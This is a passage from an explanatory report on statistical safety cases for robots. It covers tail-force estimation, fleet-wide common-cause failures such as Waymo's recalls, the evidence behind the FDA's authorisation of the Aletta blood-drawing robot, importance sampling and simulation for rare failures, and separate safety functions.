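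Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small measurements. To apply it to contact force, an engineer records the peak force X of every hand-over, chooses a high threshold u and fits a curve to the peaks above it. For a wide range of distributions, the chance that such a peak exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

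where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible force. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the chance falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, very large forces are much more likely.

In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot arm took small objects from the hands of 12 participants in 360 trials, while a sensor recorded the force 250 times a second. In 95% of the trials, the peak force stayed below 7 newtons, a level the researchers consider comfortable. This percentage doesn't show how large the forces were in the other 18 trials or how large they might become in a million more.

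Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at 7 newtons, finds a scale of 2 newtons, and wants to know how often the force would exceed 30 newtons. The scale and the 30-newton limit are invented for this example.

| Shape ξ | Chance of more than 30 newtons in one hand-over |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | zero, because the maximum is 27 newtons |
| 0 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 7,800 |

With only 18 peaks above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.24, so the engineer could hardly distinguish between these three answers using the data. The engineer would need far more hand-overs, preferably with far more participants, because 30 trials with the same person resemble each other.

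Even a large data set helps to estimate extreme forces only if they come from the same process as the ordinary ones. Peaks of 5 or 10 newtons may arise when the gripper tugs at an object before the person lets go. If the policy mistakes a wrist for a cup, the force comes from a different process, and the fitted curve contains no information about it. The robot in *ContactRL* also had a safety filter that restricted its movements, so the measurements can't show what would happen if the filter failed. Developers have to search for such failures through targeted tests or simulation.

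### When one model controls a whole fleet

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several units fail. For example, if every robot in a fleet runs the same policy, one unfamiliar situation can make them all fail.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had recalled thousands of cars earlier in the year for entering freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It resumed freeway service in the summer, but then more cars entered closed zones, and California banned Waymo from the state's freeways (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove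 into closed freeway lanes*).

An update also reaches the whole fleet, but it may not fix the fault. Federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the update meant to prevent them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A single cause can also make many robots fail at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. The millions of miles they had driven past working traffic lights had provided little evidence about how they would behave in a city-wide power cut.

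A million robot-hours provide less evidence than a million independent trials because some causes of failure affect the whole fleet at once. Suppose 1,000 tea-serving arms each make 40 hand-overs a day for 100 days without injuring anyone. If all 4 million hand-overs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be one in 1.3 million hand-overs. But a faulty update or a change in the cloud service could affect every arm for a day. For such causes, the fleet has completed only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 2.95% of days, or about one day in 34.

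If one hand-over in 100 injured a resident on such a day, there would be 400 injuries. If one day in 34 were like this, the long-run average would be about one injury in 3,400 hand-overs, nearly 400 times the bound that assumes hand-overs fail independently. Running the original 1,000 arms for more than 100 days would lower the 2.95% bound on the share of such days, but running 10,000 arms for the same 100 days would not.

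Often only part of the risk is shared. If m robots work on the same day and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, then n robot-days are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 arms and a correlation of only 0.01, the 100,000 arm-days in the example would be worth about 9,100. The correlation is hard to measure before the first common-cause failure, so developers have to justify it from what the robots share, including the policy, cloud service, suppliers and update schedule.

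The severity-weighted sum is the same for 400 fractures in one day as for 400 spread over ten years. For a care company or a local hospital, the single day would be much worse. An assessor can account for this by adding a class for events that injure many people at once, with its own rate and weight.

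## What evidence supported the first blood-drawing robot authorised in the United States?

In August 2026 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, authorised a robot called Aletta to draw blood from adults without a person guiding the needle. In the published trial, Aletta punctured 1,633 patients, drew blood at the first attempt from 94.5% of them and seriously injured none. A trial of this size can show whether the robot succeeds about as often as a phlebotomist, but it is too small to measure rare injuries. The case for the robot therefore also depends on its design, its patients and its supervisors.

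### How Aletta draws blood

The Dutch company Vitestro makes the robot, Aletta. A supervisor loads a cartridge of labelled tubes, the patient positions an arm, and one of them presses a button. *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Giesen, 2026) describes how the robot then finds a vein. (Giesen is Vitestro's chief medical officer and designed the trial.) The robot uses near-infrared light to model the arm and choose a starting position for an ultrasound probe. Ultrasound shows the vein's depth, diameter and direction, even when the vein is too deep for near-infrared light to detect. Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow, then confirms that the vessel is not an artery. Neither Giesen nor the FDA describes a similar check for nerves.

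The robot inserts the needle only if the vein's size, depth and orientation meet its criteria, according to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026). Otherwise, a phlebotomist takes over. If the patient moves too much, the needle automatically detaches and the draw stops. Other sensors can pause the robot and alert the supervisor, who must be trained in phlebotomy and may oversee up to three machines at once.

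A Vitestro executive told Albert (2025) that the robot combines AI and robotics to place the needle. The FDA's announcement doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the robot's behaviour comes from a learned policy.

### The ADOPT trial

The published results come from ADOPT, a 2025 trial in three Dutch outpatient departments, and appeared in *Clinical Chemistry* in 2026. Vitestro funded the study, and several authors work for the company or hold equity in it (Dark Daily, 2026).

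ADOPT had no comparison group in which phlebotomists drew the blood, so the researchers compared the robot with published figures. Its 94.5% success rate is within the 93% to 97% range that epocrates gives for trained American phlebotomists. Among patients who described their own veins as difficult, the robot succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for manual draws.

About ten patients (0.6%) had adverse events, all mild. The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026) mentions minor bruising and vasovagal reactions, in which blood pressure drops and the patient may faint.

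In July 2025, Albert reported interim figures from the trial that included a 99% success rate for patients with difficult veins, higher than in the final publication. The overall interim rate was 95%, almost the same as the final one. An interim figure for a subgroup can easily be too high by chance because it comes from fewer patients.

The definition of "success" also changed during the trial. According to its registry record, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), a draw in the earlier phases succeeded if any blood flowed into the tubes on the first attempt. In the last phase, all the tubes had to be full enough that the patient didn't need a second needle. Giesen says that staff asked patients whether the robot could take that day's sample, which suggests that the stricter definition applied. Under the looser one, a draw that filled only one of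 three tubes would count as a success even though the patient needed another puncture.

### Why the success rate is both 94.5% and 88.5%

The researchers screened 1,743 patients, and the robot found no suitable vein in 110 of them. Whether to include those 110 in the denominator of the success rate depends on what the rate is meant to measure. The counts of successes and failures below are calculated from the published percentages.

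| Question | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot inserts a needle, how often does it get blood at the first attempt? | 1,543 of 1,633 | 94.5% |
| From what share of all screened patients does it get blood at the first attempt? | 1,543 of 1,743 | 88.5% |
| What share of all screened patients does it puncture without success? | 90 of 1,743 | 5.2% |

A patient about to have a needle inserted would want the first figure, while a laboratory manager needs the second to plan staffing, because a phlebotomist may have to see the other 200 patients. Vitestro (2026) stated in its announcement that the 94.5% applies "when a suitable vein was identified", but a reader who overlooks this condition will expect too much of the robot.

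A developer can raise the success rate per puncture by setting stricter criteria for which patients the robot attempts. If such criteria made Aletta decline another 290 patients, including 60 of the 90 in whom it failed, its success rate per puncture would rise to 97.8%, but the share of all patients from whom it collected blood would fall to 75.3%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a failed puncture does and how long the declined patients have to wait.

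The robot's ability to decline patients also complicates the comparison with phlebotomists, who attempt many of the draws that the robot would decline. Suppose phlebotomists would succeed with 95% of all 1,743 patients, but with only 80% of the 110 whom the robot declined. They would then succeed with 96.0% of the remaining 1,633, a slightly higher rate than the robot's.

The effect could be larger for patients with difficult veins. If the robot declined 15% of them and succeeded with 92.7% of the rest, it would collect blood from 79% of the whole group at the first attempt. That is in the middle of the range for manual draws, so the robot's apparent advantage would disappear, although the patients it declined would at least avoid a failed puncture.

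A safety case for any robot that can decline a task should therefore report how often it does so for each important group of users. It should also give injury rates per puncture and per patient, including injuries that happen when a person takes over. Otherwise, a robot could look safe because people handle the riskiest patients.

### What 1,633 draws without a serious injury show

JUCM's *Blood Drawing Robot Rarely Misses. Patients Seem To Like It* states that no serious adverse events occurred in the trial. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such events is about one in 545 draws. The Mayo Clinic's main outpatient blood-collection centre sees about 1,000 patients a day, according to Albert. If robots drew blood from all of them and the true rate were at the bound, nearly two patients a day would have a serious adverse event. The trial alone can't exclude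 a rate that high, though there is no reason to expect it.

*Vitestro's robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* (Deswal, 2024) reports that an earlier phase of ADOPT had 609 participants and no moderate or serious events. Adding these participants would tighten the bound to about one in 750. But Vitestro improved the robot during the trial, for example by automating the tourniquet, so the earlier draws are weaker evidence about the authorised version.

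More data may follow, as ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* listed the trial as still enrolling in February 2026. The registry record lists 8,744 planned participants for the last phase. If the robot punctured all of them without a serious event, the upper bound on the rate of serious events would be about one in 2,900.

These bounds assume that the researchers learned of every serious injury. The registry record describes seven days of passive follow-up, which normally means that staff record what patients report but don't contact them. A patient with lasting numbness in the hand might see a family doctor instead of telling the staff. If the researchers would have heard of only half of all serious injuries, the bound from 1,633 draws would be about one in 270.

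The bounds also apply only to people like the participants. The trial excluded anyone who could not follow instructions or was pregnant, and any arm with paralysis, swelling, extensive scarring or tattoos at the puncture site. Patients also had to agree to let a robot draw their blood. Those who refused may have been more nervous than average, and perhaps more likely to faint or pull away.

Some harm might not appear among the adverse events. When Albert wrote about the robot, it could not yet check the order of the tubes with the laboratory's computer system, so the person who labelled the tubes also had to load them in the right order. If someone swaps two patients' labels, the robot can complete both draws perfectly and a doctor may still treat the wrong person. Phlebotomists can make this mistake too, but a safety case has to cover the whole process, including the work people still do.

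### How many draws would a comparison with phlebotomists need?

Human performance is an attractive standard because patients already accept the risk of a manual blood draw. Developers can argue that the robot is no more dangerous than a manual draw without deciding what injury rate is tolerable in general. They still have to choose which phlebotomists to compare it with. At Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, phlebotomists succeed at the first attempt about 92% of the time, Albert reports. Aletta's 94.5% would be an improvement there, but not at a hospital whose phlebotomists achieve 97%.

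Researchers can compare success rates with a fairly small non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. If the robot and the phlebotomists both succeed 95% of the time, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the robot's success rate is at most two percentage points lower.

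ADOPT's registry record describes a plan for such a test with only 374 participants. A sample of that size can measure a success rate of 95% to within about two percentage points. But even if nobody suffered a serious injury, the upper bound on the serious injury rate would still be one in 125.

Two rarer complications matter more for safety, namely nerve injury and accidental puncture of an artery. The number of draws needed to compare them depends on how often they happen in manual draws. The rates in this table are assumptions that show the scale of the problem:

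| Assumed rate in manual draws | Injury-free robot draws needed to show a rate no higher than this | Draws needed in each group to show that the robot's rate is less than double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 260,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.6 million |

The middle column is for a test that assumes the manual rate is known exactly. A robot has to be much safer than a phlebotomist to have a good chance of passing it. The last column is for a trial with a robot group and a phlebotomist group, in which a robot exactly as safe as the phlebotomists has an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence.

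At a manual injury rate of one in 10,000, the two groups together would need 520,000 draws. The Mayo Clinic's outpatient centre would take about 17 months to collect them if it opened every day and every patient took part. Staff would also have to look for injuries equally carefully in both groups. If they called the robot's patients a week later but waited for the others to complain, the robot would look more dangerous than it is.

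### How the FDA could decide without a tight bound

The FDA authorised Aletta through the De Novo pathway, which the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes as a route for novel devices. These devices must have low to moderate risk. The FDA has to find that the controls on a device provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, a standard that doesn't specify a maximum injury rate. General controls apply to all kinds of medical device and require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. Special controls are extra requirements for one type of device.

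The special controls for blood-drawing robots include labelling, performance testing and clinical testing, and they also apply to later products. MedTech Dive explains that the controls are meant to support the development of other such robots, whose makers can use a simpler route called 510(k) if their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Special controls can require developers to evaluate severe harms without limiting how often those harms may occur. For example, a rule reproduced on GovInfo covers a different device, which gives doctors access to blocked central veins. Its maker must show in clinical testing that doctors can insert and remove the device safely, and must evaluate all adverse events, including deaths, bleeding and perforated blood vessels.

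The FDA's announcement compares Aletta with phlebotomists only on success rate. It says the robot's rate was comparable or better "when it proceeds with a stick", including in patients with difficult veins and with varying skin tones. That rate excludes patients whom the robot declined. On safety, the announcement says only that device-related adverse events were uncommon and mild.

The clinical data behind these statements were still unpublished on 20 August 2026, according to epocrates. In early September, the FDA's product database, *TPLC*, listed the new device type in class II, the middle of three risk classes, with one granted De Novo request. The entry does not include clinical results or the text of the special controls. Outside reviewers would need the FDA's decision summary and classification order for that information. The most important details they would need from these documents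 are the number of draws, the share of patients declined and the number of machines per supervisor.

Even so, the decision seems reasonable for a device of this kind. A needle in the crease of the elbow can do lasting damage, but it is much less likely to kill than a car or a heavy robot arm. The same uncertainty about how often severe events happen therefore adds less to the severity-weighted risk. The Doppler check is meant specifically to prevent arterial puncture, and releasing the needle limits the harm if a patient pulls away.

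The supervisor's role is the least certain part of this argument. Suppose each of the three machines needs the supervisor's attention 10% of the time, at random. When a patient at one machine feels faint, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other two also needs the supervisor. An otherwise mild vasovagal reaction could cause a head injury if nobody catches the patient. Albert reports that the Mayo Clinic expected to use one supervisor per machine in its own study, so that study wouldn't show how well one person can supervise three.

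### What carries over to other robots

Other robots could copy Aletta's option to decline. The tea-serving arm could leave the cup on its tray whenever a resident's wrist is in the way, and a carer would hand the cup over. This works if declining does no harm and someone is available to take over. A robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed can no longer decline the task. Stopping is also simpler for Aletta than for a humanoid, because Aletta can release the needle so that the patient is no longer attached to a moving machine.

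Blood draws are easy to count, and each has a clear beginning and end. Hospitals also know roughly how often their phlebotomists succeed. Few care homes are likely to record how often a carer spills tea on a resident or knocks their wrist, so the developers of the tea-serving arm would have to measure human performance themselves before using it as a standard.

The results for Aletta come from people who could sit still, follow instructions and agree to take part. Many care home residents have dementia, and ADOPT's criteria would have excluded those who could not follow instructions. A developer who wants to serve these residents needs trials that include them, with consent from someone authorised to give it for them, and probably a supervisor for each robot at first.

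## Can targeted testing and simulation measure rare failures with fewer trials?

Targeted tests concentrate on situations in which a robot is likely to fail, so they find failures much sooner than ordinary trials do. Testers can convert the results into a failure rate if they know how often each situation occurs in service. The estimate may still be far too low if the robot also fails in situations that the tests rarely include. Simulators make it practical to run millions of trials, but a safety case then needs evidence that simulated failures match real ones. For rare injuries, collecting that evidence is about as hard as measuring the injury rate directly.

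### Finding failures and estimating their rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Developers search for failures mainly to learn what to fix. If a search produces 40 collisions in 100 runs, the 40% doesn't measure how often the robot collides in service, because the search selected dangerous runs. Many searches also keep finding the same failure and miss others, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

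Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, searched for the limits of a simulated robot arm that used an ordinary program to pick up objects and put them down. Kim first ran 10,000 trials that varied eight properties of the task, including the object's mass, its friction and the number of obstacles. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of them. Kim then ran another 10,000 trials in the ranges where the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and the success rate rose to 63.9%. The arm and its program were the same in both stages, so the difference came from the choice of trials. Neither figure shows how often the arm would succeed in service, because the trials didn't follow the mix of objects in any particular factory.

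The search did help to map where the arm fails. Kim fitted a formula for the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

Under the paper's formula, a 100-gram object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43 and a one-kilogram object needs 0.82, though the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object. A developer could use such a boundary to exclude heavy, slippery objects from the robot's permitted use.

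Kim also trained a model to predict which trials would fail. Given one failed and one successful trial, it rated the failed one as riskier 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model trained only on data from the first stage. The better model was trained on twice as much data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from targeting.

A map of task success can be misleading about safety. The arm mostly ran out of time with slippery objects. It succeeded more often when friction coefficients were above 0.77, but 43% of its remaining failures were collisions.

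### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to calculate a failure rate from targeted tests. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in service and q(x) the probability that the testers choose it. They draw N scenarios from q and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the robot failed in trial i and 0 if it didn't. If the testers choose a scenario 500 times as often as it occurs in service, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every scenario in which the robot can fail.

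Suppose a long sleeve hides the resident's wrist in one hand-over in 1,000. The tea-serving arm hits the wrist in 10% of these hand-overs and never in any others, so the true collision rate is one in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary trials, the testers would probably see no collision. They instead stage the sleeve problem in half of the trials, using a dummy hand:

| Situation | Share in service (p) | Share in the test (q) | Weight (p/q) | Trials | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
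|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeve hides the wrist | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| All other hand-overs | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The arm collides in 5% of the test trials, which is 500 times the true rate. The weighted total is 0.1 collisions in 1,000 trials, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, and the testers would need about 530,000 ordinary trials to match that precision.

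### How a badly chosen q misleads

Suppose the arm has a second weakness that the testers don't know about. In one of every 1,000 hand-overs, the resident starts to stand up, and the arm hits them in 30% of those cases. This adds three collisions per 10,000 hand-overs, which brings the true collision rate to four in 10,000.

In the 500 ordinary trials, someone would stand up only about once in every two test series. The testers have an 86% chance of seeing no collision involving someone standing up. Their estimate then stays near one in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate, and the standard error looks as small as before. If they do see one, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 10,000, five times the true rate. The average over many test series would be correct, but a developer normally runs only one.

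By the rule of three, the collision rate in ordinary hand-overs could still be as high as 0.6% after 500 trials without a collision. The testers could therefore report a rate of one in 10,000 only by assuming that the arm is safe whenever the wrist is visible. A safety case would need separate evidence for that assumption.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that such an underestimate can occur with no warning sign in the data. In a version of the paper's example, a system fails if a measurement with a standard normal distribution rises above 4 or falls below −3. Testers who know only about the upper limit, and so draw values centred on 4, will estimate a failure probability of about 0.003%. The true figure is 0.14%, about 44 times as high. Only about one in 800 billion of the testers' draws would fall below −3.

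To avoid this, Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, so the result is an upper bound. The guarantee holds only if a system that fails under some conditions also fails whenever those conditions get worse. Learned policies may not behave this way. For example, an arm might detect a hand in bright light and in dim light but miss it in the glare of a low sun.

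*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) presents a method that searches for several separate failure regions, so testers are less likely to miss one. The paper still describes plain random sampling as the most robust method, because it requires no assumptions about where the failures are.

### Dietrich and colleagues: an upper bound from targeted tests

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine a targeted search with an upper confidence bound. They begin with a set of starting conditions that a simplified calculation considers safe, such as the distances and speeds at which a car should be able to brake in time. A more realistic simulator then shows how often the system fails from within that set. The method has four steps:

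1. A surrogate model, which is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, learns from each run which starting conditions lead to failure. Most new runs are close to the predicted boundary between success and failure, and some are random in case there are failures elsewhere.
2. The researchers enclose the predicted failures in a simple geometric shape.
3. They draw a share α of the test runs from inside the shape and the rest from normal operation. This mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α), so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the result.
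4. They calculate the weighted failure rate Z and the variance V of the weighted results, then add a margin for chance.

With a probability of at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

The middle term is small when the surrogate predicts the failures well. The last term depends only on the number of runs, the confidence level and α.

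In the first experiment, a car had to brake behind another without hitting it. The simplified calculation assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². It crashed from 0.845% of the starting conditions, all in a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the new bound and the true rate shrank to about a tenth of its original size, while the gap for the standard bound from ordinary sampling shrank only to about a third.

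The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay between two heights. Targeted sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate and ordinary sampling gave 1.43%, each from a million runs and at 99.9999% confidence. The true rate was about 1.37%. The surrogate missed some failures, and the researchers drew only 15% of the runs from its predicted failure region.

A difference of 0.05 percentage points would seldom change a decision. Both systems failed about once in 100 runs, far more often than a robot could be allowed to injure someone. The advantage disappears at much lower failure rates. At 95% confidence, the last term of the new bound is at least 8.6/N, while N ordinary trials without a failure give a bound of 3/N. The new bound can therefore be lower only if ordinary testing of the same length would produce about 18 failures or more.

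For the 1,000 hand-overs in the table above, the bound would be 1.7%, whereas 1,000 ordinary hand-overs would probably have given a bound of 0.3%. Targeting gives a precise estimate of the failures the testers know about, but a guaranteed bound must also allow for failures elsewhere, which the targeted trials give no information about.

### Importance sampling with learned robot policies

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to test learned policies. Their simulated four-legged robot failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Seeing 100 failures would have taken about 280,000 ordinary runs, but they estimated the failure rate from 120,000 weighted runs.

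The researchers also ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm had to place a banana on a plate, favouring banana positions that looked difficult. The estimated failure rate was 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't account for any type of failure that didn't occur in them.

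He and colleagues used one learned risk model to select training scenarios, to determine when a specialist policy should take over from the normal one, and to select test scenarios. If the model underestimates the risk of a situation, the specialist policy gets little training in it and may not take over when it occurs, and the tests will seldom reveal the problem. A safety case would be stronger if someone else chose the test scenarios with a different model.

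The experiments took place away from people because seeking out failures can cause more collisions and dropped objects. He and colleagues say their results do not certify the robots as safe around people.

### SureSim: correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. Testers create a simulated copy of each real scenario and run all the copies. They then repeat a random selection with the real robot. The estimate of real performance is

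average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

Suppose the tea-serving arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated hand-overs. The testers repeat 50 of them with the real arm. It succeeds in 40, whereas the simulated arm succeeded in 44 of the same 50. The simulated success rate is therefore eight percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 82%.

SureSim also calculates a confidence interval. A poor simulator widens the interval but does not invalidate it, as long as the scenarios are a random sample of the operating conditions. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate such a sample, because most of their extra simulated objects came from an online collection and had no real counterparts.

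In one experiment, a policy trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1. The 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.187 with 60 real objects alone, and 0.16 with 700 extra simulated objects added. With simulation, the researchers could have matched the real-only interval using over 25% fewer real trials. For a second, more general policy, the reduction was over 20%.

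Simulation didn't help with the second policy, which nearly always succeeded and had an average real score of 0.983. The simulator could not predict the few poor results (the correlation was −0.05). More simulated runs would not fix this, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about the difference between simulated and real scores.

The same problem would arise with rare injuries. SureSim helps only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores do. For a rare event, this roughly means the simulator must be wrong less often than the event occurs. If the tea-serving arm injures a resident in one hand-over in 10,000, the simulator must mispredict fewer than one outcome in 10,000. To confirm this, testers would need about 30,000 paired hand-overs without a misprediction, as many as they would need to test the injury rate directly.

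### Where simulators are weakest

Simulation is usually limited less by the number of runs than by the fact that its results apply only to the simulated robot. Kim's simulator completed 10,000 runs in about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, the three million failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would take 56 days on one card or one day on 56 cards, though a large learned policy would make each run slower.

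Results can differ greatly even between simulators. Kim trained a version of NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65% of trials in one simulator and in none of 68 scenarios in another. The simulators differed in objects, scenes, physics and graphics, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. All seven learned models that Kim tested scored zero in the second simulator, so they may also have failed because of a mismatch in how they received images or sent commands.

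Contact is particularly hard to simulate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, explain that real materials deform under pressure and that friction changes with speed. Simulators usually model contact at single points, with simplified friction. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes such simplifications to the amount of computation that realistic contact requires. A simulator may therefore correctly predict that the tea-serving arm touches the resident's forearm but get the force wrong, and the force largely determines whether the resident is hurt.

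Simulation of soft objects is improving. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, modelled a plush toy and a rope as networks of springs and fitted the springs to videos of a person handling them. Success rates in this simulator correlated with real-world success rates at above 0.9. A standard simulator reached a correlation of only 0.237 for the rope and couldn't simulate the toy stably.

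The researchers tested each version of a policy in only 16 to 27 real trials, which is enough to rank policies but far too few to check rare failures. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the rates agree, because a simulator that always showed half the real failure rate would still have a perfect correlation. For a human forearm, developers could fit the model's springs to gentle contact, but they can't film a robot breaking bones to check the model at dangerous forces.

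Human behaviour may be even harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow preset movements and have only basic reactions to the robot. Researchers often check these simulated people against very few real ones. *A Human-In-The-Loop Simulation Framework for Evaluating Control Strategies in Gait Assistive Robots* (2025) compared its simulated walker with one healthy 28-year-old man, who probably walks quite differently from most people who need such a robot.

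*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users of AI cooking assistants with a larger group of 45 people. The simulated users behaved like the real ones in most respects but spoke to the assistants much more often. If simulated care home residents also talked too much, they would warn the tea-serving arm more often than real residents do, and the simulation would show too few collisions.

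### The operating conditions are also an estimate

Importance sampling treats p as known, but developers usually have to estimate it from records. If the care home's staff watch 2,000 hand-overs and see a sleeve hide the wrist twice, their best estimate of how often this happens is one in 1,000, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about three in 1,000. Using the upper bound triples the estimated collision rate from the sleeve problem to three in 10,000.

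*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of software agents built on language models, argues that a small usage log rarely justifies assuming a single pattern of use. It therefore calculates reliability for a range of patterns. Robot developers could do the same and report the lowest reliability. They would still have no estimate of how often situations missing from the log occur, and people may change how they reach for a cup once they are used to the arm.

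### Which claims can a safety case still make?

One of Dietrich's co-authors works at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* acknowledges that a bound from this method is valid only if the simulator or test set-up represents the real system well enough, the assumed operating conditions are appropriate, and the statistical requirements are met. DNV still considers such a bound valuable evidence, especially when these assumptions are explicit.

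A developer might claim with 95% confidence that, with this version of the policy, the tea-serving arm presses on a simulated forearm with more than 30 newtons in fewer than one in 100,000 hand-overs. The developer would also name the simulator and the records used to set the mix of hand-overs. Testers could then use a force-measuring dummy to check whether the simulated forces are realistic, at least in the situations they stage.

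A claim about one physical situation needs fewer assumptions. After 50 collisions in 500 staged hand-overs with a sleeve hiding the dummy's wrist, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the arm hits the wrist less than 13% of the time in that situation. This figure doesn't depend on how often sleeves hide wrists, so another care home can multiply it by its own frequency, provided its residents' sleeves and movements resemble those in the test. Neither claim would cover a resident who stands up during a hand-over, unless someone had thought to simulate or stage that.

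## Can a separate safety function carry the claim when the learned policy cannot?

Developers can put a simpler safety function between a learned policy and the robot's motors. The policy proposes movements, and the safety function limits them or stops the robot. A safety case can then rely on the safety function's failure rate instead of the policy's. This works well when the danger is an accidental collision and the robot can stop safely. It works poorly for robots that have to lift or pierce a person, and for humanoids, which may fall when they stop.

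### What the safety case has to show

Suppose the developers of the tea-serving arm claim that it injures a resident in fewer than one hand-over in 10,000. A protective stop that only just meets level d fails dangerously about once in 4 million of the arm's hand-overs. Even if every such failure injured someone, the failures would account for only about 1/400 of the permitted injuries. Retraining the policy wouldn't change that failure rate, as long as the stop stays the same and the policy can't interfere with it. The rest of the permitted injuries have to cover those that happen while the stop works as designed.

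DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) applies the same reasoning to force measurements. Testers may rely on a speed or force limit only if it is a safety function. Otherwise they have to switch the limit off or assume the worst case. So even if a policy has learned to move gently, testers measure the hardest contact that the safety functions would allow.

The policy still affects how useful the robot is. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* warns that robots which only avoid contact may stop so often that people can't work with them. A filter that acts only at the last moment may have to intervene abruptly, or may have no safe movement left.

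### Keeping a distance

The simplest arrangement stops the robot before a person can reach it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the formula from the standard ISO 13855 for the distance between a light curtain and the danger:

S = K × T + C.

K is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand gets through the curtain before the curtain detects it. If a robot stops within 0.3 seconds and the curtain detects objects at least 30 mm wide, the distance for a reaching hand is 73 cm.

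In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person continuously, and the robot slows down or stops as the gap closes. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 made the distance calculation for this method mandatory (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

The tea-serving arm could not deliver a cup if its safety function relied on distance alone. If the arm needed 0.3 seconds to stop and its designers assumed a hand speed of 2 metres a second, it would halt 60 cm from the resident's hand. It needs either a limit on contact force or a better prediction of where the resident will move.

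### Limits on force and speed

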